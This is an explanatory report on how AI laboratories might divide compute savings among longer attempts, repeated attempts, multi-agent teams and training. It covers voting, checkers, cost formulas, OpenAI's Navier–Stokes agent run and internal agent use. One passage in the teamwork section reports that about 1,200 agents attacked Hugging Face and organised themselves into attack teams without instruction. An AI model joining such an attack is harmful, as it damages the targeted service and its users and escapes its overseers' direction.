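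When a laboratory has no test for correct answers, it can use majority voting, which takes the most common answer from separate attempts. In experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, this raised the smallest model's accuracy on school arithmetic by about 10 points, while forcing the model to reason longer on the same budget lowered it by about 12. Voting depends on wrong attempts giving different answers. If 30% of attempts reach the correct answer and 40% make the same mistake, adding more attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

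The programming results of Yang and colleagues show most clearly how much the choice of checker matters. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for 100 problems, and at least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 cases. When the models read their own three programs and picked one, they submitted a correct program in only 376 cases, fewer than the 419 they had solved with a single attempt. Most of this loss occurred because the judging step often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases brought the total to 437. Running all three programs on the example inputs supplied with each problem, and keeping the one that passed the most, brought it to 453. This also cost 12% to 49% less, because no model had to act as judge.

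In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, the model's judgement was only slightly better than a vote. Across 292 sets of three attempts, the model gave 186 correct answers and voting gave 182, a difference that chance could explain. Qwen3-Next found 38 correct answers but submitted only 30.

Knowing whether an answer is right can also help a model that is still working on a problem. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they were not. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, this feedback made no clear difference to how many problems the models eventually solved. The models could already run code to test their ideas in those tasks, so the feedback may have added less.

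OpenAI's agents did well at writing kernels partly because the task has an unusually good checker, which much of AI research lacks. To find out whether a new training method works, a laboratory may have to train a model with it, which can cost far more than generating the idea. In such work, cheaper tokens let the laboratory generate candidates faster than it can test them.

### The same budget spent in different ways

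If a fixed sum can pay for one long run or several short ones, comparing success rates alone would favour the long run, which costs more and usually succeeds more often. Dong and Shigida derive a measure that takes the cost into account. Suppose a method costs c dollars per attempt and succeeds with probability p. A budget of C dollars pays for C ÷ c attempts, so the chance that all of them fail is

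(1 − p)^(C ÷ c)

Taking the logarithm and changing its sign turns this into

C × [−ln(1 − p) ÷ c]

Suppose each attempt with a method costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. If the whole budget C goes to that method, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^(C/c). This chance is lowest for the method with the highest value of −ln(1 − p) ÷ c, called negative log failure likelihood per dollar. If the budget is split among methods, moving money from a method with a lower value to the one with the highest reduces the chance that every attempt fails. The best plan is therefore to repeat one method until it succeeds, as long as the budget is large enough for many attempts.

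Suppose a single answer costs 10 cents and is correct 30% of the time, while an agent costs 40 cents and succeeds 60% of the time. Dividing −ln(1 − success rate) by the cost in dollars gives the single answer a score of 0.357 ÷ 0.10, or about 3.6, and the agent 0.916 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.3. For the price of one agent run, the laboratory could buy four single answers, and if the attempts are independent, at least one would be correct 76% of the time.

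Dong and Shigida tested this on 216 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, with a limit of $2 per problem. They compared repeated single answers with SWE-agent, a program that lets a model write, run and debug code, and with three SWE-agent runs that split the budget equally. Repeated single answers solved more problems at every budget and difficulty level, for every model they tried. Single answers also did better per call to the model, so the agent's longer prompts do not fully explain the gap. Agents often persisted with an algorithm that was too slow or made small changes to an approach that could not work. On one problem the researchers examined in detail, the cost of an agent run rose almost with the square of the number of calls.

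This is good evidence for short, self-contained puzzles with a perfect checker, since the Codeforces judge reported for free whether each program was correct. It covers only one agent framework, with models that newer ones have overtaken, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. The formula also holds only for one problem with a fixed p, and using an average over many problems can give the wrong answer. Suppose a method that costs $1 per attempt always solves the easier half of a set of problems and never the harder half, while a $4 method solves any problem 75% of the time. Using their average success rates, the formula gives the $1 method a score of 0.69 per dollar and the $4 method 0.35. But repeating the $1 method never solves more than 50% of the problems, while using each method once, for $5 per problem, solves 87.5%. Dong and Shigida acknowledge that a mixture can be best when methods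 succeed on different problems.

Harder tasks need longer runs before extra attempts are worth having. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole token budget with ten runs that had a tenth of it each, counting ten runs as a success if any one of them succeeded:

| Tasks | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pulled ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
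| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

Below the totals in the last column, a single run did better than ten, because a tenth of the budget was too little to finish the work. Splitting the budget helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where a real user would have no answer key to identify the successful run. On the two software sets and FrontierMath, where code can check the result, splitting gained between 3 and 6 points. Newer models also benefited less. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. If that trend has continued, a laboratory with a recent model and a hard task would usually do better to spend a small saving on longer runs.

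Yang and colleagues compared the options on 350 tasks across four kinds of work. In mathematics and programming, models either made two attempts and chose one by a simple rule, made three and judged them, or criticised and revised a single answer. In apps and at the command line, where actions are hard to undo, models either drafted two or four plans and carried out one, or reviewed their progress as they went. The table gives the average change from a single ordinary attempt, in percentage points.

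| Work | Two candidates | Three or four candidates, judged by the model | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60 tasks) | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming (100) | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Work across apps (160) | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line (30) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The −8.6 for programming comes from the faulty judging step. Using the example inputs to choose among the same programs would have given +6.8. The losses in app work are also weak evidence about planning, because two of the five models often failed to produce a plan in the required format and never started the task. The study tested self-revision on only two models. Its budgets were upper limits, so the options cost different amounts. In mathematics, for example, three attempts and a judge raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 46 correct answers to 52, but also raised its average cost per problem from 5 cents to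 almost 18.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 problems with one attempt each, for about 10 cents a problem. An earlier paper by Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) had raised hopes that a small model with more computing power could replace a larger one. According to Yang and colleagues, that result held mainly in mathematics and for problems that the small model already solved some of the time. Their own comparison uses customer prices, not serving costs, so the ranking could differ for a laboratory running its own models. Still, it suggests that before adding attempts, a laboratory should check whether it could run a better model with the same chip time.

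In all these comparisons, the attempts stay separate until the end, unlike in systems where agents share findings as they work. The comparisons also cover only one problem at a time, but a laboratory with other tasks waiting could use the tokens for those instead.

### More effort or a larger task

Agents use far more tokens per task than they did two years ago, partly because the tasks have become larger, so the increase alone doesn't show that progress depends on more expensive reasoning. An agent that uses 2 million tokens on a job that takes a person one hour and 20 million on a ten-hour job is using 2 million tokens per hour of human work on both. If it uses 20 million on the one-hour job, it is putting ten times as much effort into the same work.

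AISI's data suggest that larger tasks need more tokens even when the agent works efficiently. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, its researchers compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens rose as a power of that time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied considerably around this trend, and nobody has yet shown that it holds outside software and hacking.

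The distinction matters for interpreting time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it completes with a given reliability. AISI uses 80%. For the best models on its hacking tasks, raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the horizon sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. For tasks at the horizon, the budget per hour of human work therefore rose from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. So a factor of 7 in the budget went with longer tasks, and only the remaining factor of almost 3 was extra effort per hour of work. This split is approximate because it is based on token limits rather than the tokens agents actually used.

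The same figures give a rough estimate of the effect of a small saving. If the horizon rises smoothly between the two budgets, it grows as the budget to the power of 0.65. A saving that allows a quarter more tokens would then lengthen the horizon by about 16%, from 2 hours to roughly 2 hours 20 minutes. This looks larger than the gain of a point or so on a benchmark, but both may describe the same improvement, because a 16% longer horizon may let the model solve only a few more tasks in a test set.

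A limit on tokens can also distort comparisons between models. It cuts off the longest tasks first, so it holds back a strong model more than a weak one that would have failed those tasks anyway. AISI found that the upward trend in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Some of the apparent benefit of extra reasoning therefore comes from removing a limit that was too low for the newer models to finish. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work.

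Comparing token use per hour of human work shows whether a longer horizon comes from a better model or from more spending. If a new model doubles the horizon by using twice as many tokens on tasks twice as long, each hour's worth of work costs the same as before, and further gains of this kind needn't make AI labour more expensive relative to people. If it needs six times as many tokens, each hour's worth costs three times as much, and further gains of this kind would soon eliminate any cost advantage over human workers. McFadyen and colleagues found signs of the first pattern. Newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, and on four of the six task sets they also used fewer output tokens on tasks they could solve. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, there was no clear saving.

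## Many agents working on one problem

Agents can work as a team instead of making separate attempts. They divide a problem into parts, send each other messages as they work and combine their results. Writing and reading the messages and combining the results all use tokens, so when a laboratory spends its savings from cheaper inference on larger teams, only part of the extra tokens go into the problem itself.

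### One round of teamwork

Suppose ten agents have to make a training program run faster. The lead agent reads the code, lists the slow parts and divides them among the team. Some work is duplicated because all ten agents have to read much of the same code, which a single agent would have read once. Two agents may also trace different symptoms to the same bug and both fix it.

As they work, the agents post what they find. An agent that needs the new data format has to wait until another agent settles it, or guess and perhaps redo the work later. The lead agent can't finish merging the changes until the slowest agent has reported. It then runs the tests, finds that two changes conflict, and assigns the next tasks.

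A simple model shows how these costs add up. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours. Two of those hours go on planning and merging, which nobody can divide, and the other eight split evenly among n agents. Each agent also spends 0.02 hours, a little over a minute, reading messages from each of the others. The team then finishes in

2 + 8 ÷ n + 0.02 × (n − 1) hours

and uses 10 + 0.02 × n × (n − 1) agent-hours in total, if waiting costs nothing.

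| Agents | Hours to finish | Agent-hours used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 18 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 41 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 208 |

These numbers are invented, but *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real teams. Performance rose and then fell as the number of agents increased, while token use grew with the square of that number. Larger teams can save some of these tokens by communicating only within small groups, but one group may then never learn what another has found.

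Splitting a job can also save chip time. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of five subtasks that don't depend on each other. An agent doing them in sequence has the first four in its KV cache when it reaches the fifth, whereas five separate agents would each have only their own subtask in the cache. If all the chip time went to rereading the cache, the five agents together would need a fifth as much.

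Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes in a team, just as they do in separate attempts, and an error in one agent's message can also spread to agents that would have avoided it. Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated answers are worth. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, the average of N answers is only as reliable as the average of

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

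independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent agents, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small pilot how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and whether that number has a ceiling or keeps growing. This matters most when agents vote on an answer. Agents working on different parts of a job contribute even if they share every weakness, though they may all get stuck at the same kind of step.

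### From assigned roles to trained teams

Until recently, people designed the teams of agents. For Claude Research, a 2025 product in which several copies of Claude search for information together, Anthropic wrote prompts that created a "search subagent" and a "citations subagent" and fixed how many agents to start. According to Epoch AI, the team did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's internal test but used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from cooperation and how much from the extra tokens.

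In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that such hand-written structures would fade away. Early language models needed prompts like "let's think step by step" until training made these prompts unnecessary. Epoch AI expected the same to happen with teamwork, because laboratories had the computing power to train copies of a model together, and an agent in the middle of a task has more information about how to divide it than a person writing rules beforehand. Training could also stop a model from starting 50 agents on a simple job. Epoch AI thought major announcements within a year or two would not be surprising.

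OpenAI now trains its models partly in environments with other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together, according to Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on cooperation between agents. In interviews from September 2026, summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI, he said cooperation was very difficult to train because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He attributed the improvement mainly to the models becoming more capable and general, and has not said what else changed.

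The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that OpenAI's models could organise themselves. About 1,200 of them shared a message board, and hundreds formed teams and divided up the attack without anyone telling them to. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design organisations for agents much as they build companies, but he writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he was wrong. Agents that organise themselves don't need someone to write a plan for every team, but they still have to read each other's messages and wait for each other's results.

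### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest known case of agents cooperating on one problem is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found a case in which this happens, 88 hours after the company launched the first agents.

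OpenAI began the run on 1 September with an internal model more capable than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It gave different groups of agents different versions of several famous problems. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and produced a solution after about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each, and fed those back as new prompts. Partway through, it also switched the agents to a more fully trained version of the model.

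Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of running time for one agent. The true figure is probably lower, since many agents joined late. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, so each averaged 13 million over the 88 hours, or about 1.2 million per eight-hour day. That is near the low end of Epoch AI's range of 800,000 to 8 million for an AI researcher, though it doesn't count what the agents read.

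The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour. Ten thousand agents form roughly 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged a direct message, although one post can reach many readers. On average, the team wrote 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, so most of the writing seems to have been work on the mathematics rather than conversation. However, OpenAI hasn't published how many tokens the agents used to read messages or how often they repeated each other's work.

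OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call described in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which implies $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was closer to $1 million. The cost of running the internal model is not public.

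#### What others have verified

OpenAI published a 166-page written proof and a second version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Lean can establish that a statement follows from the accepted rules of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

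Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found several mismatches. For example, to bound one quantity, the written proof needs information about four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and his colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they argue that it doesn't guarantee the written proof, and they make no claim about whether that proof is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

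The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", and described its evaluation process as deliberately unhurried. The Lean check gives the theorem strong support, but independent peer review of the written proof was still incomplete later that month. The figures for agents, hours and tokens come from OpenAI.

The theorem covers a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it, which the official problem allows. Most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without a force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a separate proof of that version, but nobody outside their team had yet reported confirming it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

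#### How much the 10,000 agents contributed

Nobody is known to have repeated the run with fewer agents. Brown said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and that he had no evidence the run needed 10,000. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. Brown gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

That percentage is an opinion, but there are good reasons not to credit the result entirely to the size of the team. The agents also had a new model, the Euler result and selected ideas from other groups, and they built on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. The Euler run used about a hundredth as many agents, but it tackled a different problem, so comparing the two runs can't show how much the number of agents mattered.

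Much smaller teams of agents have also produced notable mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a version of Claude had proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, lie where the hypothesis places them. The previous best was about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the model coordinated about sixty agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, around 1/4,000 of the Navier–Stokes total. The problems may differ greatly in difficulty, so this doesn't show that sixty agents could have solved Navier–Stokes, but it weakens the case that research of this kind requires 10,000.

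### What larger teams add

In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam reviewed the evidence on agent numbers and concluded that more agents help mainly with speed. He argues that gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He describes several ways results could change as the number of agents grows. The table applies four of them to a 20% cut in serving cost, which lets a laboratory run 25% more agents.

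| Results grow as | Agents needed to double results | Gain from 25% more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 2 times as many | 25% |
| Number to the power 0.5 | 4 times | 12% |
| Number to the power 0.2 | 32 times | 5% |
| Number to the power 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2% |

On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points. If a tenfold increase adds five points, 25% more agents add about half a point. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests a logarithmic curve or an even flatter one, though he would like more data and expects to revise his view as it arrives.

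Experiments on voting support him. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tested teams of identical agents, with the same model and prompt, that vote on an answer. Accuracy rose over the first few agents, then the gain from each new one fell towards zero. Across seven benchmarks, two different agents matched or beat sixteen identical ones. This is what the formula for correlated errors predicts, and it suggests that a laboratory should vary its agents before adding more.

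Adding more agents can lower accuracy when they discuss their answers. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, going from one agent to eight lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from 2024, by about 27% on abstract algebra and formal logic. The drop seems to have come from redundant and inconsistent reasoning among the agents. Results on factual questions were more mixed. Accuracy sometimes fell as the first agents were added, then partly recovered in larger teams because their members contributed different knowledge.

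Researchers from NTT Research and Harvard tested groups of AI agents on a game in which each agent sees only part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best. According to *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, while larger ones split into opposing camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses. The best number is specific to this game. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* adds that how the agents communicated also affected the outcome, and that putting a stronger model in charge improved it considerably.

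In these tests, the whole group gives one answer, which leaves little work to divide. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) instead gave teams of ten and twenty agents many tasks that required them to help each other. A baseline of perfect cooperation completed 100 tasks with ten agents and 204 with twenty, so there was enough work for the extra agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 77 with ten agents. Most models completed more tasks in total when the team doubled, but efficiency fell steeply because agents struggled to answer requests and hand in finished work on time.

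Other studies hold the budget constant, which is closer to the choice a laboratory faces when it decides how to divide a saving among different uses. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) used 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a home. A search procedure improved the agents' instructions, with the same total number of model calls for a single agent as for a team with separate roles. The team scored 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference of about two tasks that chance could easily explain. When the researchers gave the team two to three times as much computation, the team and the single agent both completed 73.9% of the tasks.

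Whether several agents do better than one can also depend on how many tokens they have. *PACE* (2026) discusses experiments by Tran and Kiela on questions that require linking several facts, comparing a single agent with agents that debate each other on the same number of reasoning tokens. Debate was 7.7 points better at 100 tokens, a limit so low that it cut off the reasoning in both arrangements. Once a single agent had room to finish its reasoning, debate did worse, by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points between 1,000 and 10,000.

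### Finishing sooner and getting further

One objection to all these results is that the agents had little training in teamwork. Researchers assembled most of the teams with prompts and fixed rules, from models that developers had trained mainly to work alone. Understanding AI expects that teams may improve as companies get better at training agents to cooperate. Such training could plausibly reduce duplicated work and needless messages. It would help less with tasks where each step depends on the one before, and copies of one model would probably still share many of its blind spots.

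The newest evidence only partly supports the objection. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic, which has also been working on cooperation between agents, tested teams of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents for the Claude Opus 5.5 system card. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more brought much smaller gains. So the flattening isn't limited to old models with improvised teams, although better training could still change the team size at which it begins.

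In the same tests, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 when each team had two hours to work. The smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents made the work faster but didn't improve the final result.

For a job as large as the Navier–Stokes run, using fewer agents and waiting longer may not be realistic. If the work divided perfectly, 1,000 agents would need 37 days to put in the same 880,000 hours, 100 agents would need a year, and one agent would need a century. A 20% cut in serving cost would pay for 12,500 agents instead of 10,000, and at best they would finish in 70 hours instead of 88. They would need more than 70 hours if the additional agents repeated work or waited for others.

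Teams may also solve problems that a single agent can't solve in any amount of time. A long job eventually exceeds what one agent can keep in context, and summaries of earlier work lose details that separate agents could each preserve. In a paper released on 17 September 2026, researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams scored higher than individual agents on some benchmarks, even when the individual agents had plenty of time and resources, and that only the team reached the end of one task. Understanding AI notes that the advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress, and says it is still unclear whether the result holds beyond these few examples.

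## Dividing a saving, and what laboratories have done

A laboratory can use spare chip time for longer attempts, more attempts, larger teams, more tasks or training a better model. Economists' standard rule is to give each additional hour to whichever use gains most from it, until one more hour would be worth the same in all of them. Moving time between uses then can't improve the total.

The rule assumes diminishing returns, where each hour added to a use is worth less than the hour before. Repeated attempts fit this pattern well, but half a training run may be worth almost nothing because the model isn't ready until the end. Managers therefore have to compare a complete training run with everything else the same chips could do in those weeks or months.

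### More attempts or more tasks

In the running example, the laboratory's trillion tokens a day are enough for 1 million attempts. If each researcher-day counts as one task, the laboratory makes four attempts at each of 250,000 tasks. The four attempts start together so that the answer arrives quickly. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, all tasks are equally valuable, and a perfect checker picks out the correct answers without using any compute. At least one of the four attempts then succeeds 76% of the time, by the coverage formula, and the laboratory solves about 190,000 tasks a day.

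After a 20% cut in serving cost, the same chips can make 1.25 million attempts of the same length, or 1 million that are 25% longer. The table assumes that longer attempts raise the success rate by one percentage point, about the gain the benchmarks suggested.

| Use of the saving | Tasks tried | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the saving | 250,000 | 4 | 190,000 |
| Longer attempts | 250,000 | 4 | 193,000 |
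| A fifth attempt | 250,000 | 5 | 208,000 |
| More tasks, four attempts each | 312,500 | 4 | 237,000 |
| More tasks, one attempt each | 1,250,000 | 1 | 375,000 |

A fifth attempt matters only if the first four fail, which happens 24% of the time. It then succeeds 30% of the time, so on average it adds 0.07 solved tasks, compared with 0.30 for a first attempt at a new task. As long as there are new tasks to try, the rule favours a single attempt at each.

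Most of the improvement in the last row comes from changing how the laboratory divides its tokens, not from cheaper inference. Before the saving, the laboratory could have solved 300,000 tasks by making one attempt at each of a million. Dividing its tokens differently adds 110,000 solved tasks, and the saving adds another 75,000. If the laboratory had already balanced its tokens across its uses, a small saving would be worth about the same in any of them.

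However, a laboratory may run out of tasks worth doing. If it has only 250,000, it can't use its tokens on additional tasks, and the best choice in the table is a fifth attempt at each. With 500,000 tasks, it would make two attempts at half of them and three at the rest, solving about 292,000.

More valuable tasks warrant more attempts. If ordinary tasks are plentiful, a task worth ten times as much as an ordinary one warrants seven attempts, and one worth a hundred times as much warrants thirteen. Each attempt is 30% less likely to be needed than the one before, so even for a very valuable task it soon becomes better to use the next attempt on something else. A laboratory that cares about only one problem has no other use for the tokens, so this calculation sets no limit, and the laboratory may as well keep trying until it succeeds or runs out of money.

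If speed doesn't matter, the laboratory can make its attempts at each task one after another and stop when the checker accepts an answer. It then never makes an attempt on a solved task, so 1.25 million attempts solve 375,000 tasks however it divides them, provided there are enough tasks and every attempt has the same 30% chance of success. The lower numbers in the table result from making the attempts simultaneously.

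Real tasks differ in difficulty, so failing at one is a reason to move on to another. If a model has a 60% chance per attempt of solving half the tasks and no chance of solving the rest, a task it has failed four times is almost certainly one it can't solve. A fifth attempt would have only a 1.5% chance of success.

#### When checking is expensive

If a checker takes tokens to build, repeated attempts become more attractive, because the laboratory can reuse the checker for each attempt at the same task. Suppose writing a reliable test takes 4 million tokens per task, as much as four attempts. With its 1.25 trillion tokens, the laboratory could then make one attempt at each of 250,000 tasks and solve 75,000 of them. With four attempts per task, it could try only 156,250 tasks but would solve 119,000. A fifth attempt per task would reduce the total solved to 116,000, so four is the best number.

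Other checks, such as training a small model to test an answer, take as much chip time as before when inference gets cheaper. Suppose inference becomes 20% cheaper, and each test takes as much chip time as an attempt did before the saving. An attempt and its test together used to take 2 units of chip time, and now take 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so the laboratory can make and test only 11% more attempts.

### Training a better model instead

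A laboratory can also keep producing the same number of tokens and use the freed chips for training. Epoch AI has a simple model of this choice, based on what it calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI: a company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. In the model,

output is proportional to I × T^c

where I is the computation spent on running the AI, T is the computation spent on training it, and c measures how well training substitutes for inference. If c is 1, a model with ten times the training computation needs a tenth of the inference computation for the same output. Epoch AI's earlier work suggested a value of about 1, with substantial uncertainty.

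If a company uses 10²⁶ operations for training and the same number for inference, and c = 1, doubling either amount doubles output. Doubling both quadruples output, because the company gets twice as many copies and each makes better use of its computation.

The same formula can compare two uses of a 20% saving. Running more copies multiplies output by 1.25, whatever the company's starting point. The gain from training depends on how the company divided its chips before the saving:

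| Share of chips used for training | Output after running more copies | Output after training with the freed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 times | 1.60 times |
| 50% | 1.25 times | 1.20 times |
| 75% | 1.25 times | 1.07 times |

A company with a quarter of its chips in training gains much more from extra training, but it would have gained from moving chips to training even without the saving. With c = 1, the best division is half and half, and cheaper inference doesn't change it, because better software multiplies output by the same factor at every division.

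These results depend heavily on c. If c were 0.5, the company that divides its chips equally would gain only about 10% from training. The formula also assumes that doubling the number of copies doubles the output, which is reasonable for separate tasks but greatly overstates the output of agents working together on one problem. Where extra agents add little, training looks better than it does in the table.

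Epoch AI cautions that the trade-off usually holds only over a few orders of magnitude. Training can't keep reducing the computation per token indefinitely, and at some point more training stops improving the model's performance on the task. A laboratory can also use extra tokens right away, but it benefits from extra training only after the model is finished.

#### Training a model for repeated attempts

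A laboratory that knows it will make many attempts at each problem may want to train a different model. A common guideline, named after the Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This is meant to produce the best model for a given training budget, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) works out how the choice changes when the laboratory also has a fixed budget for attempts.

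Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. Making k attempts with it takes about 2 × N × k operations for each token position in the answer. If the compute budgets for training and inference are both fixed, halving N lets a laboratory train on twice as much text and make twice as many attempts. The smaller model is less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but the extra text and attempts may more than make up for that.

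The researchers fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then compared the best small, heavily trained models with the best ones chosen using the guideline. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model chosen using the guideline had 455 million parameters and could make about two attempts within the inference budget. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on about twelve times as much text, could make 27. The smaller model's coverage was 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for the larger one.

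Smaller models did better on all eight tasks in the study. They also did better after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, although the best amount of initial training was then somewhat lower. The recommended models changed little between inference budgets, so if tokens became 20% cheaper, a laboratory already planning many attempts probably wouldn't need a different model.

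These models all had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than the ones laboratories use for research, and the researchers chose tasks simple enough for models of that size. The comparison also assumes a perfect checker, and the cost formula leaves out the time spent reading the KV cache.

The result doesn't conflict with Claude Opus 5.5's success in mathematics with single attempts. Roberts and colleagues compared small and large models that had the same training budget. A laboratory choosing between its existing models may find that the larger one was also trained with far more computation.

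### Agent use inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither company has fully disclosed how it divides its chip time, but both have reported how much they use agents internally. According to Infobae, each researcher at OpenAI ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October 2026, eleven times as much as in May. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, so the October figure is about 46 hours a day, or almost two agents running continuously for every researcher.

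OpenAI had reported a different ratio in September: 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday and notes that the total includes subagents, the additional agents that an agent starts to help it. The 3.1 isn't directly comparable with October's 5.7, because people take days off. If researchers work five days a week, the 5.7 corresponds to about 8 agent-workdays per human workday.

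The company also valued each researcher's use at the prices it charges customers. The August figures come from OpenAI, and TechRadar gives those for the following two months:

| Month in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The median in the table quadrupled in about two months, which matches the trend Emberson fitted to this spending in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI. In October, the heaviest users' spending more than doubled, while the median rose by 62%.

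Researchers also began to supervise more agents at once. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four at once at some point, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. It also describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its people.

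Those answers suggest that researchers find agents very useful, but they don't show whether OpenAI should run more of them. The survey question was about losing access altogether, but the allocation rule depends on the value of one additional agent. A researcher might give up a great deal to keep the first four agents and almost nothing to add a seventeenth.

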